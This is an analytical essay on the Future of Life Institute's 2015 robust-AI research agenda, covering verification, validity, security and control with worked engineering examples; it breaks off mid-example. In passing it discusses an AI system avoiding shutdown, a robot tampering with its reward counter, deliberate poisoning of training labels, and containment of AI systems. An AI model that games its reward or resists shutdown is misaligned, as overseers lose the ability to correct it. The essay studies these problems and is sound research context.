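# Robustness in the Future of Life Institute's 2015 research priorities: verification, validity, security and control

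## The 2015 document and the state of AI when it was written

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* is a research agenda of about a dozen pages by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the Oxford researcher Daniel Dewey and the physicist Max Tegmark. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that tries to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm, circulated it in January 2015 with an open letter that over 8,000 people later signed. The paper lists research in economics, law, ethics and computer science that could help society gain the benefits of artificial intelligence (AI) and avoid its pitfalls. It uses "robust" to mean that the benefits are guaranteed, which requires AI systems to do what people want. It groups the computer science research under four headings, verification, validity, security and control, which the institute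 soon used in a call for grant proposals.

### The conference, the letter and the gift

The priorities document came out of the institute's conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, paid for the conference. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists an organising committee that included the three founders of the AI company DeepMind, Peter Norvig of Google, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, and Russell and other academics. About 80 people attended. The organisers admitted no journalists and barred anyone from repeating a speaker's words without permission. They did not make the meeting public until it was over, according to *Slides online from The Future of AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

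The conference programme had four main sessions, on AI's economic impact, how and when researchers might create human-level AI, the "intelligence explosion" (rapid, sustained self-improvement by machines), and law and ethics for autonomous systems. Economics and law, which became two of the document's three short-term topics, each had a session, but the computer science of robust systems did not. The organisers listed the problem of making autonomous systems do what we want in the law and ethics session, and the problem of containing a dangerous system in the intelligence explosion session. The division into verification, validity, security and control therefore probably owes more to the people who drafted the document than to the conference programme, although participants may have worked on it in the afternoon breakout groups.

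The Future of Life Institute's open letter became public on 12 January and has the same title as the document, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. In four paragraphs, the letter's signatories recommend "expanded research" to make increasingly capable AI systems robust and beneficial, and refer readers to the attached document for examples. The signatories include Norvig, Horvitz, Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and the DeepMind founders, as well as Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, four of the people most responsible for the rise of deep learning. HuffPost's *Future of AI at SciFoo 2015* reported more than 6,000 signatures in 2015, and the count later passed 8,000.

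Conn (2015), in *2015: An Amazing Year in Review*, recalled that few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before the conference and that "essentially everyone" there had signed the letter by the end. Conn was writing in the institute's own newsletter, and signing did not commit anyone to much. The letter opens with the successes of AI, mentions the eradication of disease and poverty as a possible benefit, and does not mention superintelligence. Tegmark had wanted a text that could unite people who feared superintelligent machines with people who thought the press was maligning their field, such as Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI. The long list of names is good evidence that researchers found the subject respectable, but weak evidence that they agreed on the dangers or had studied the four headings.

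Musk announced at the end of the conference that he would give the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said, in a remark the institute quoted when it announced the grants. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, which had helped to organise the conference, reported on 15 January that most of the money would go to technical AI research and the rest to economics, law, ethics and policy. CSER (2015) listed Musk among its advisers. The first round of grants came to about $7 million.

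### What AI was in early 2015

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* assumes that its readers are researchers who know the field's basic vocabulary. Its central term is the *agent*, a system that perceives its environment and acts in it. A self-driving car is an agent because it takes in camera images and sends out steering and braking commands. In this tradition, intelligence loosely means the ability to make good decisions, plans or inferences. The paper describes the previous 20 years of AI research as mostly the study of how to build agents with this ability.

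A programmer can write an agent's rules by hand or let a program find them. In *machine learning* the program starts from a model, which is a mathematical function f with many adjustable numbers θ, called parameters. It also needs training data, for example photographs x₁ to xₙ with their correct labels y₁ to yₙ. Training means searching for values of θ that make the average error small:

(1/n) · Σ error( f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ )

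The sum covers only the training examples, so a low training error does not show how the model will treat a photograph unlike any of them.

A *deep neural network* is a model with many layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple non-linear function and sends the output to the next layer. The weights are the model's parameters, and training sets their values. A large network in 2015 had tens of millions of them. An engineer can inspect every weight and still have little idea why the network mistook a cat for a dog.

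*Reinforcement learning* suits problems in which nobody can supply the right answer for each case. The agent acts, the environment changes, and the agent receives a number called a reward. The designer decides what earns reward and leaves the agent to discover how to get it. Over many trials, the learning algorithm adjusts how the agent chooses actions so as to increase the expected total reward. This total is usually written r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

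*Formal proof* comes from a different part of computer science. Suppose a program sorts lists of numbers. Testing it on a thousand lists shows only that it worked on those thousand. A proof starts with a precise statement of the requirement (for every possible list, the output contains the same numbers in ascending order) and derives it from the program's code by logical steps that a computer can check. The proof therefore also covers lists that nobody has tested. But it establishes only the requirement as written, so if the requirement is written carelessly, the proof can be valid even though the program doesn't do what was intended.

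Deep learning, or machine learning with deep neural networks, had by then produced several striking results. In 2012 a network trained by Alex Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton won ImageNet, a contest in sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. Its five best guesses missed the correct label for 15 per cent of the images, against 26 per cent for the runner-up. In 2013 DeepMind combined a deep network with reinforcement learning to play seven Atari video games from the pixels on the screen, and beat a skilled human player at three of them. In 2014 Sutskever and two colleagues at Google trained networks that translated English into French slightly better than a standard statistical system. Each of these systems could do only the task it was trained for.

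Russell, Dewey and Tegmark list image classification, speech recognition and machine translation among AI's "remarkable successes", along with autonomous vehicles and walking robots. They credit shared theory, data and processing power. They never use the term "deep learning" in the body of the document, and they mention neural networks once, in a sentence about earlier attempts to verify them. They mostly have in mind agents of the kind described in Russell and Norvig's textbook, with separate modules for prediction, goals and choice of action, where an engineer can say what each part is for. Much of the later history of verification, validity, security and control concerns what happens to them when the system is one large trained network.

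### The text and its versions

The earliest surviving text of Russell, Dewey and Tegmark's *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (January 2015) is a revision. It is marked "Last updated January 23, 2015", eleven days after the letter became public, and a footnote mentions an "initial version". Its bibliography cites a website accessed on 27 November 2014, which suggests that drafting began at least five weeks before the Puerto Rico conference. The participants probably commented on a text that the authors had brought with them, although Conn calls the document the conference's "key product".

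The same footnote credits János Kramár and Richard Mallah, both members of the institute, with "major input". The institute's *The Future of AI*, a booklet of participants' biographies, describes Kramár as a mathematician and statistician who had spent a year in algorithmic trading, and Mallah as head of AI research at Cambridge Semantics, a software company. About twenty people gave feedback, including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Horvitz, Tom Dietterich and Bart Selman. Dietterich was then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. Horvitz and Selman had chaired its 2008–09 panel on the long-term future of AI, which the authors present as a forerunner of their own effort. Economists and legal scholars also commented. Hinton, LeCun, Bengio and Sutskever are not named, though the list ends with "many others".

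*A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, a longer companion written at the institute, was meant for people who might apply for grants. It reused most of the text of the priorities document, for which it thanked Russell, Dewey and Tegmark. It added questions about which kinds of software bug would be most dangerous in a very capable system, how to contain such a system by software or hardware, and how to detect an intent to deceive, along with chapters on forecasting and policy. The survey called its list early and incomplete and hoped that applicants would propose missing topics.

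Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) published the priorities document at the end of the year as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, in the winter issue of the AAAI's *AI Magazine*. Their names now appeared under the title. The preprint they posted in February 2016 (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) is nearly identical. The two are easiest to tell apart by the number of signatures they give for the open letter, which is "nearly 7000" in the magazine and "over 8,000" in the preprint.

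The December version differs little from the January one and keeps the four headings and their definitions. Under verification, it cuts a passage on making strong statements about the performance of learning algorithms, which had pointed to Bayesian quadrature, a statistical method for estimating integrals and the uncertainty in those estimates. Under validity, it drops three suggested techniques for programming ethical reasoning. It also rewords the account of inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what someone wants by watching what they do. The January version assumed that the person being watched was a reinforcement learner, while the December version assumes only that the person is "rational or nearly rational". A new conclusion answers critics who had called the agenda "anti-AI", a label it "vigorously contest[s]".

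Every version contains an incorrect back-reference. The long-term part on validity refers to strong guarantees for machine learning as a topic already highlighted under short-term validity, but that section does not highlight them. The closest match is a passage on learning algorithms that appeared under verification in the January version and was later removed. In the survey, the back-reference at the same point is to the "reliable generalization of concepts", which is also missing from its short-term section. An earlier draft probably contained a passage on learning that was cut. The published short-term section on validity covers false assumptions, badly written requirements and machine ethics, while how learned concepts carry over to new situations comes up only as a long-term concern.

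### Two horizons and an insurance argument

The document has a short-term and a long-term part. The short-term part begins with economic questions about which jobs automation will affect and when, which markets it will disrupt, which policies could soften the impact, and whether measures such as gross domestic product still capture what matters. It then covers law and ethics, including liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, privacy and the professional duties of computer scientists. Its last section, "Computer Science Research for Robust AI", contains the four headings of verification, validity, security and control.

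The long-term half keeps the headings of verification, validity, security and control, but drops economics and law. It covers systems that could learn with human-like breadth and outperform people at most cognitive tasks, which changes the problems under each heading. For example, short-term control includes returning control of an automated car to its driver, while long-term control means keeping authority over a system that has reasons to avoid being switched off.

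Russell and colleagues knew that many readers would think the second half of the document premature. They argued that although researchers disagree widely about whether human-level AI will arrive in the foreseeable future, few would say with great confidence that the chance is negligible. Confident denials have a poor record: in 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine", less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction, and in 1956 the Astronomer Royal called interplanetary travel "utter bilge". They also argued that a modest investment in research can be justified without a high probability, just as people insure their homes without expecting a fire.

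The document gives no formula, but its argument is based on expected loss. Let p be the probability of a disaster, L the loss it would cause, r the share of that loss that research would prevent, and c the cost of the research. The research is worth funding if p · r · L > c. With invented figures, a 1 per cent chance of losing a trillion dollars would justify spending up to $10 million on research that removed a thousandth of the expected loss.

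Writing the argument out this way exposes gaps that the analogy hides. A householder insures against a fire, but the probability discussed in the document is that AI research *succeeds*. The argument therefore needs a reason to think that success could go badly, which the document gives only later, under validity and control. The term r is also a problem, because an insurer pays out when the house burns, whereas a research programme may find nothing of use, particularly if it starts decades before anyone knows what the dangerous systems will look like. The historical examples are also selective, since AI has its own record of confident predictions of success that turned out to be wrong.

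None of this defeats the case for a modest investment, which is all the 2015 document argues for. If L is large enough, a small p and a small r are sufficient to justify it. The AAAI panel had reached a similar position in 2009. Its members were on the whole sceptical of an intelligence explosion but still thought that research on understanding and verifying complex systems would be valuable. However, the insurance argument doesn't help in deciding how to divide the money among the four headings. That depends on r, how much work under each heading could achieve, and in January 2015 there was very little evidence about that for systems that learn.

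## Robustness as guaranteed benefit, and its division into four

*Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* uses "robust" to mean that AI's benefits to society "are guaranteed", which requires AI to do what we want. Statisticians and engineers had for decades used the word to mean something narrower and easier to check.

### Robust to what?

In statistics, a method is robust if its results change little when some of its assumptions are wrong. Suppose five people measure the same object and get 9, 10, 10, 11 and 10, but someone types the last figure as 100. The mean jumps from 10 to 28, while the median, which is robust to this kind of error, stays at 10.

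Control engineers design for a range of possible machines. If a cruise control holds a steady speed in every car weighing between 1,000 and 1,500 kilograms, it is robust over that range, and the engineer promises nothing about a car of 2,000 kilograms. In machine learning, a robust model keeps performing well when its inputs are disturbed or differ from its training data. One common version requires the model f to give the same answer for every input x′ close to the original x:

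f(x′) = f(x) whenever the distance between x′ and x is at most ε

All three senses of robustness have the same form. Someone names a set of disturbances, such as typing errors, car weights or small changes to an image, and then shows that performance stays acceptable under all of them. The claim covers only that set, but other people can test it.

The 2015 definition covers whatever the system meets, without specifying a set of disturbances, and it concerns the outcome for people, whereas the narrower senses concern performance on a task. A cruise control that steadily holds the wrong speed is robust in the engineer's sense but useless to the driver. Conversely, a system with an unreliable image classifier may still be safe to use if it stops and calls a person whenever its sensors disagree. Russell and colleagues don't always follow their own definition. Under security, they write of "robustness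 against exploitation", which is the older sense with hackers as the disturbance.

The word "we" is also ambiguous. A system that does what its owner wants may not benefit society, but the definition treats the two as one requirement. The document discusses some conflicts between them in its part on law and ethics, for example in the question of whether oppressors would favour autonomous weapons. The discussion under the four technical headings mostly assumes that the people in charge of a system want something good.

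The institute repeated the definition word for word in its first call for proposals, *Grants RFP Overview* (2015). It softened the wording in its second, *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017), where the benefits need only "have some guarantees". It kept the rest of the sentence, including the requirement that AI systems do what we want. The institute did not explain the change. The second call was limited to research relevant to artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that can outperform people at all cognitive tasks, for which a full guarantee is hardest to imagine. But the softer phrase also fits the 2015 document better than the original does. Russell and colleagues introduce verification as how to "prove" that a system has certain properties, and a few lines later they describe it as methods that "yield high confidence".

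### The four headings and their source

The priorities document introduces the four headings with short definitions, and gives three of them a slogan.

| Heading | What the research should achieve | Slogan |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Prove that a system satisfies certain formal properties | "Did I build the system right?" |
| Validity | Ensure that a system that meets its formal requirements has no unwanted behaviours or consequences | "Did I build the right system?" |
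| Security | Prevent intentional manipulation by unauthorised parties | none |
| Control | Enable meaningful human control after the system begins to operate | "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" |

The first two slogans come from software engineering, although Russell and colleagues give no source for them. GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* credits the pair to Barry Boehm, an engineer at the American defence contractor TRW. In his version, verification means asking "am I building the product right?" and validation means asking "am I building the right product?" The usual reference is Boehm's *Verifying and Validating Software Requirements and Design Specifications* (1984), published in the magazine *IEEE Software*. It followed his conference paper *Guidelines for verifying and validating software requirements and design specifications* (1979).

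Boehm's 1984 article also defines the two terms formally, and UC Irvine's lecture slides *Requirements Verification and Validation* (2010) reproduce the definitions. Verification checks whether the products of one phase of development fulfil the requirements set in the previous phase. Validation evaluates the software at the end of development to ensure that it complies with its requirements. Read literally, the definition of validation would let a program pass by following a bad requirement, which is the kind of error Boehm's question about the "right product" is supposed to catch.

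Other engineers defined validation more broadly. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) describes it as proving that a system meets its operational goals. In their textbook on software testing, Pezze and Young say that verification compares one description of a system with another, such as a design with its specification, while validation compares the system with its intended purpose. The 2015 heading of validity follows this meaning and covers what can still go wrong after a system has met all its formal requirements.

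Boehm had practical reasons for asking his questions in the present tense. In *Seven Basic Principles of Software Engineering* (1983), he used data from TRW and IBM to show that errors in requirements and design outnumber coding errors on large projects, and that an error costs more to correct the later it is found. He advised validating continuously, while mistakes are still cheap to fix. Russell and colleagues moved the questions into the past tense ("Did I build ..."), as though the system were finished. This allows for their third question, about what to do if a finished system turns out to be wrong.

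How new it was to add security and control depends partly on convention. Collofello (1988), in *Introduction to Software Verification and Validation*, a teaching module for software engineers, set security and safety aside and said that the literature normally did the same. In 1993 the National Research Council counted both as part of a system's technical correctness. It also observed that practitioners had come to treat verification and validation as a single activity. A separate heading for security is still useful because engineers should reason differently about rare events when there is an attacker, who may start with a combination of inputs that would occur by chance only once in a billion hours.

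Software maintenance was a forerunner of control. Software engineers have always corrected programs after delivery, and Collofello lists such changes among the things that need checking. But an ordinary program does not hinder the engineer who replaces it, and it rarely has to return control of a moving vehicle to a person within seconds. Russell and colleagues therefore needed a heading for systems that keep acting while people try to correct them.

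### Deriving the headings from one conditional

In their section on validity, Russell and colleagues give the general form of a verification theorem: if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. They use it to explain how a system can pass verification and still do harm. They do not apply it to security or control, so extending it to all four headings is an interpretation of the document.

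Let D stand for what people actually want from the system. D follows if three things are true:

1. If φ, then ψ.
2. φ is true of the world in which the system operates.
3. If φ and ψ, then D.

Verification establishes the first statement, and validity concerns the second and third. If the second is false, the theorem still holds but does not guarantee that the system satisfies ψ. If the third is false, the system meets its specification but people dislike the result. Russell and colleagues also point out an intermediate case, in which a system satisfies ψ and the result is bad only because φ is false. The third statement includes φ because a requirement that is sensible in the environment its author assumed may be harmful in another.

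Security protects the second statement against someone trying to make it false. If D fails anyway, control means that people notice the failure and then stop the system or change it so that all three statements hold from then on.

Only the first statement can be proved mathematically. The second is a claim about the world, which engineers can only support with measurements. The third contains D, which nobody has written down formally, and Russell and colleagues accept that this makes it impossible to verify a specification. The point was familiar in software engineering. *Verification and Validation (V&V)*, a textbook chapter based on an international standard for safety-related systems, notes that the idea of what software "is intended to do" is informal and must partly remain so. Collofello reports the view of the software-testing researcher William Howden that there are no absolute proofs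 of correctness, only proofs that one description of a product is equivalent to another. If that is right, research under the four headings can't guarantee benefits in the sense of the 2015 definition, but it can deliver "some guarantees", which is a reason to prefer the later wording.

The three statements also show roughly where effort would help most. Let a, b and c be the probabilities that the first, second and third statements are false. The probability that the system fails to do what people want is then at most a + b + c. As a hypothetical example, if a is one in a million and b is one in a hundred, making the proof ten times more reliable hardly changes this bound. Better knowledge of the roads, or of whatever else φ describes, would help far more.

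### An automatic braking system

In an invented example, a car brakes by itself when its sensors detect a stationary object ahead. Its engineers assume (φ) that the sensors detect every such object from at least 40 metres away and measure the distance to within 1 metre, that the brakes respond within 0.2 seconds, and that the tyres can slow the car by at least 7 metres per second every second. They require (ψ) that the car never hits a stationary object at speeds of up to 20 metres per second (72 kilometres an hour). The program applies the brakes when the measured distance falls to 35 metres.

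A car travelling at speed v, with a response time t and a deceleration of k, needs a distance of

v · t + v² / 2k

to stop. At 20 metres per second this is 4 + 28.6, or 32.6 metres. The object is at least 34 metres away when the measurement reads 35, so the car stops with more than a metre to spare. Verification means proving this for every permitted speed, and proving that the program really applies the rule. Suppose a programmer has rounded distances up to the next 10 metres. The program then treats a reading of 35 as 40 and does not brake until the reading falls to 30, which is too late. An attempt to prove the theorem would expose the mistake, even if nobody had tested the car at its top speed.

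Now suppose that the program is correct but the owner drives in the rain on worn tyres, which can slow the car by only 5 metres per second every second. The car needs 44 metres to stop and has 34. This is a failure of validity, because φ is false. The other kind of validity failure occurs when the car brakes hard for an empty cardboard box and the lorry behind runs into it. The car has satisfied ψ, but ψ covers only objects in front.

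An attacker could send a false message over the car's internal network reporting that the car is standing still. The engineers had assumed, perhaps without writing it down, that the speed reading was true. The attacker could also replace the braking program. This second case fits the derivation less neatly, because the environment may still match the engineers' description while the system is no longer the one they verified. The derivation covers this case only if φ includes the assumption that the verified program is the one running.

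Control covers the driver's ability to cancel a false alarm by pressing the accelerator, and the manufacturer's ability to correct the program in cars already on the road. But a driver might cancel the braking by mistake, so the engineers have to weaken ψ to allow for this. An attacker could also use the channel through which the manufacturer sends corrections. Making a system easy to change for the sake of control therefore conflicts with security, unless the system can verify who is authorised to change it.

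### Four hard cases

On an icy road, the car might slow by only 1 metre per second every second and need 204 metres to stop from its top speed. By the document's account, this is a validity failure because φ is false. But the engineers could have included ice in φ. The theorem would then be false, and anyone trying to prove it would find out before the car was sold. To make it true, the engineers would have to limit the car to about 8 metres per second in icy weather. So whether the same crash belongs under validity or verification depends on which assumptions the engineers wrote down.

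Under verification, Russell and colleagues also suggest a way around the problem, which is to prove that a system acts correctly given the knowledge it has, without modeling the real environment. The engineers could prove that the car always brakes as well as its own estimate of the road surface allows. Ice would no longer make an assumption false, but the proof would no longer guarantee that the car stops in time. If a vandal had poured water on the road on a freezing night, the crash would presumably count as a security failure, even though the car and the ice would be the same.

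Suppose the car recognises pedestrians with a trained model, and an outsider slips mislabelled photographs into the training data so that the model overlooks people in yellow jackets. This belongs under security because it is intentional manipulation by an unauthorised party. It also violates the assumption that the labels are correct and undermines the statistical guarantees that Russell and colleagues discuss under verification. Those guarantees mostly assume that the training examples are drawn independently from the same source as the cases the model will later process.

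If a tired employee had attached the same wrong labels by mistake, training would have produced the same model and the same accidents, but the cause would have been a false assumption rather than a security failure. The distinction matters for prevention. Checking a random sample of labels is a reasonable defence against tired employees, whose mistakes are scattered, but a weaker one against an attacker who needs only a few wrong labels and can choose plausible ones.

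Suppose a warehouse robot earns a point whenever a counter registers a delivered parcel, and it learns to tamper with its reward by writing to the counter directly. Russell and colleagues put this problem under long-term validity and compare it to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target. If ψ is "obtain as many points as possible", the robot satisfies ψ, but ψ is wrong, as it is for the document's robot vacuum cleaner, which dumps its dirt to clean it up again. The engineers also assumed that the counter counts parcels, and the robot has made that assumption false. This resembles an attack, and Russell and colleagues mention attacks from "within" a system when they discuss long-term security. It is also a control problem, because people can no longer correct the robot by changing what they reward.

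This case is harder to fit into the schema than the other three. A theorem of the form "if φ, then ψ" is most useful when φ describes something outside the system, such as the weather. Here, whether φ is true depends on what the robot does, so the engineers would have to show that none of its actions, including those it has not yet learned, can make φ false.

Russell and colleagues place bugs in training code under verification, where they mention the standard problem of proving that a program correctly implements, say, a reinforcement learning algorithm. Suppose a bug makes the training program skip every photograph taken at night. The model does well in daytime tests but misses pedestrians after dark. The cause is a programming error that a proof could have caught. To an investigator at the scene, though, the failure looks like a problem of validity, because it resembles a distribution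 shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use.

In machine learning, the answer to "Did I build the system right?" depends on whether "the system" means the training program or the trained model. The program's specification is to carry out a particular algorithm on particular data, while the model's is to do a task such as detecting pedestrians. A correct training program can produce a bad model if the data are poor, and a faulty one can produce a model that happens to work.

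### Failures or methods?

Russell and colleagues introduce the headings by writing that different ways in which a system may fail "correspond to" different areas of research. The hard cases don't each fall under one heading, as a reader would expect from this, and the three statements suggest why. If D fails, at least one of the three must be false, so verification and validity together cover every possible failure. Security picks out some of those failures by their cause, which is an unauthorised person with a purpose. Control is a way of responding to any of the failures, so it doesn't pick out a kind of failure.

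Even this coverage depends on whose wishes D represents. If a drone's owner uses it to injure a neighbour, the drone may be doing exactly what its owner wants, under effective human control and with no unauthorised party involved. This could be called a validity failure if ψ should have ruled out such uses, but then validity would include most of law and ethics, which the document treats separately.

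The headings do better as a list of methods. Each definition in the document begins with "how to" and a verb (prove, ensure, prevent or enable). Boehm had proposed that the items in such a list should be independent, so that a project can follow all but one and still violate the remaining one, and that together they should cover the field. The four headings are independent, since a team can prove its program correct, choose sensible requirements and keep intruders out, and still forget to provide an off switch. Boehm admitted that he could not show absolutely that his own seven principles covered their field. The best he could do was to take more than 100 known rules of good practice and show that most of them followed from the seven. In one trial, three people independently judged the same list of rules and largely agreed.

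People in a similar trial of the 2015 headings would probably agree more about how to classify research projects than about how to classify accidents. Someone who writes proofs is working on verification whatever the proofs are for, but the crash on the ice could reasonably go under at least two headings. The headings are therefore good enough for a funder sorting applications, but less helpful to an investigator who wants to know what went wrong.

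Reading the headings as methods also helps explain why, in the long-term part, Russell and colleagues suggest building secure "containers" for AI systems in case the problems of validity and control are not solved. Security techniques restrict what a program can reach, so they serve as a second line of defence when the other methods fall short. This role would be harder to explain if security were a category of failure, because a system that simply has the wrong goal has no obvious connection with security.

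## Verification: proving properties of systems that learn

Verification was the area where Russell, Dewey and Tegmark could already cite results. *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* names two: seL4, an operating-system kernel whose designers had proved it correct, and HACMS, a programme at the American defence research agency DARPA to build vehicles that hackers could not take over. Both concern conventional software, and how far their methods carry over to software that learns depends on how the proofs worked and how much effort they took.

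### A proved kernel and a drone that resisted attack

A kernel is the part of an operating system that has unrestricted access to the hardware, so a single error in it can undermine every program on the computer. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) wrote a kernel in 8,700 lines of C and proved that it always follows its specification, which describes what each request to the kernel should achieve but not how. To do this, they wrote a more detailed description that sits between the specification and the code. They proved that the code does only what the detailed description allows, and that the detailed description allows only what the specification allows. The kernel therefore never crashes or enters an infinite loop, and no malformed request can subvert it.

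In proving the theorem, Klein and colleagues assumed the correctness of the hardware, the start-up code, 600 lines of assembly language and the compiler, which translates C into machine instructions. Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, later proved that the machine code matches the C code, so they no longer had to assume that the compiler was correct. Klein and colleagues also acknowledged in the 2009 paper that a proof like this can't show whether the specification describes what users expect.

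Designing and programming the seL4 kernel took about 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, of which 11 went into work specific to seL4 and the rest into general tools and research. Most of the effort went into invariants, which are facts that must be true before and after every operation. One example is that a reference to a certain kind of record always leads to a record of that kind. The team proved more than 150 invariants, and a change in one part of the kernel could break an invariant that another part relied on. One new feature affected less than 5 per cent of the code but required about a person-year of new proof.

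In *The HACMS program*, Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) compared seL4 with CompCert, a C compiler that took three person-years to write and prove correct. They suggested two reasons for the difference in effort. Correctness is easy to define for a compiler, since the translated program must behave like the original. A compiler also works in separate passes, more than ten in CompCert's case, and each pass can have its own proof, whereas the parts of a kernel all depend on one another.

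CompCert also provides some of the best evidence that such proofs are worth having. In 2011 the computer scientist John Regehr reported that his team had found 325 bugs in C compilers by feeding them random programs. A few were in CompCert, but only in its unproved front end and its model of the hardware. Tests using six years of processor time found no errors in the part the proof covered.

DARPA's HACMS programme extended formal verification from single programs to whole vehicles. *High Assurance Cyber Military Systems* calls for a "clean-slate, formal methods-based approach". The programme began by giving professional hackers six weeks with an ordinary quadcopter and its source code. They learned to connect to it in flight, make it ignore its operator, crash the operator's computer and fly the aircraft themselves. Researchers then rewrote most of the software and proved, among other things,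 that the aircraft discards any message without valid credentials. The hackers had another six weeks with the new version and could not break in.

In the second phase the engineers added unverified software, a camera program running on Linux, and used seL4 to confine it to its own partition of the computer. The hackers received full administrator rights inside that partition, and in one test they attacked from there while the quadcopter was flying. They destroyed the camera program but could not get out of the partition or disturb the flight. The same defence held on an unmanned Boeing helicopter. Fisher and colleagues point out that the tests excluded physical access and that the programme assumed the hardware was correct.

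### Proving an agent part by part

Russell and colleagues hoped to do for AI agents what these engineers had done for aircraft. They imagined a "componentized architecture", in which engineers would prove something about each of an agent's modules and combine the results. HACMS used this method, which engineers call assume-guarantee reasoning. In its simplest form it needs two proofs:

1. If φ, then α.
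2. If α, then ψ.

Together they give "if φ, then ψ". In the automatic braking system described earlier, α could be the sensor module's guarantee that it detects every stationary object in range and measures its distance accurately. The team that verifies the braking program needs to know only α, not how the sensors work. If the sensor team changes its design and proves α again, the braking proof remains valid.

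Suppose one network replaces both modules and turns camera images into braking commands. Training adjusts all the weights together to reduce a single error at the output, and no layer has a task of its own. An engineer can calculate what range of numbers the tenth layer might produce, but has no basis for saying which numbers it should produce, and so cannot write down α. Retraining makes the problem worse because it can change every weight in the network. Even a small change to seL4 took a person-year of work because it disturbed a few shared invariants.

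Keeping the modules separate doesn't fully solve the problem if one of them learns. A camera module's guarantee would have to cover "every stationary object", and nobody has a formal definition of which arrays of pixels show one. The camera program on the HACMS quadcopter raises the same difficulty. The engineers avoided it by isolating the program, which was enough because the aircraft could fly without it. Isolation can't protect a car that relies on its camera to brake, because when the camera module misses a pedestrian, it sends the brakes a well-formed message that the road is clear.

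Modular proof still works where engineers can state the requirement in terms of something simple to measure. HACMS added a formally verified monitor in its third phase that overrides the other software when the aircraft is about to leave its permitted area. The monitor needs the aircraft's position and a map of the boundary, and it works the same way whether the route came from a person, a conventional program or a neural network. Staying inside the area is a useful requirement, though a much weaker one than flying sensibly.

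### When a proof costs too much

*A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* raised the possibility that better software engineering standards, rather than proof, might be the way to gain high confidence in a complex AI system. Or formal verification might be best in the long run but "prohibitively expensive" for the teams closest to building superintelligence when they need it. In either case, the survey recommends finding out which bugs would be most hazardous. Candidates include numerical errors that don't show up in short tests, and bugs that appear only with certain libraries or graphics processors, disappear when a programmer runs a debugger, or depend on the timing of parallel processes. The proposed remedies include programming languages that stop the program when a number grows too large for its storage, and better quality control for popular machine learning libraries.

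This was sensible advice for large neural networks, since their training code is conventional software that runs on thousands of processors at once. Proofs and engineering standards also overlap more than the survey's alternatives suggest. Fisher and colleagues describe Infer, a tool that Facebook built to check every change its programmers make. Infer proves only the absence of two common kinds of error, but it takes less than ten minutes, which is fast enough to make it a standard step, and programmers must deal with its findings before their change goes in. But neither Infer nor a better library shows what a network will do after training.

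### How many examples a guarantee needs

Statistics can provide another kind of guarantee, a limit on how often a learned system will be wrong. Russell and colleagues complained that such limits mostly apply to unrealistic settings and even then require "prohibitively large sample sizes". They gave no calculation, but the simplest bound in the field illustrates the problem.

Let H be the set of functions that the training program could produce, and |H| their number. Call a function bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction ε of new cases. The probability that a particular bad function gets one random example right is less than 1 − ε, so the probability that it gets m independent examples right is less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). Since H contains at most |H| bad functions, the probability that *any* of them fits all the training data is at most |H| · e^(−εm). To push this below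 a chosen δ, one needs

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

The network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 had about 60 million parameters. If each is 32 bits, the network is one of at most 2^(1.92 billion) possible functions, and ln|H| is about 1.33 billion. For an error rate of 1 per cent (ε = 0.01), m is about 130 billion examples. δ hardly affects this result, since ln(1/δ) is only about 14 even when δ is one in a million. The network's designers had 1.2 million photographs, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the number required.

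The derivation assumes that the examples are independent and come from the same source as the later cases, that H is fixed before anyone looks at the data, and that training ends with no errors on the examples. The result is also an average, so a pedestrian detector with an error rate of 1 per cent could make all its errors at night.

A sample of 130 billion examples is enough to guarantee the result, but it may be far more than necessary, because the bound counts every possible setting of the weights equally. If engineers could compress the trained network into a million bits by a method chosen in advance, and the compressed network still fitted the data, about 70 million examples would be enough by the same formula.

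Testing the finished network on fresh examples requires fewer examples. H then contains a single function, so ln|H| is zero and the formula gives a sample size of ln(1/δ)/ε. For an error rate of 1 per cent and a δ of one in a million, about 1,400 test cases without an error are enough. Sample size becomes a serious obstacle again when failures must be very rare, since an error rate of one in a million requires about 14 million faultless tests. The assumption about where the cases come from is harder to fix, because testing on daytime photographs cannot support a guarantee about performance at night, however many photographs are used.

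### Bounding what a network can do

Another approach avoids that assumption by covering every input in a region, however unlikely. The engineer takes a trained network, with its weights now fixed, and tries to prove that for all inputs in the region the output stays within certain limits. A network with two neurons is enough to show how this works:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

ReLU, a simple non-linear function used in many neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose both inputs lie between −0.1 and 0.1, and y must never exceed 0.25.

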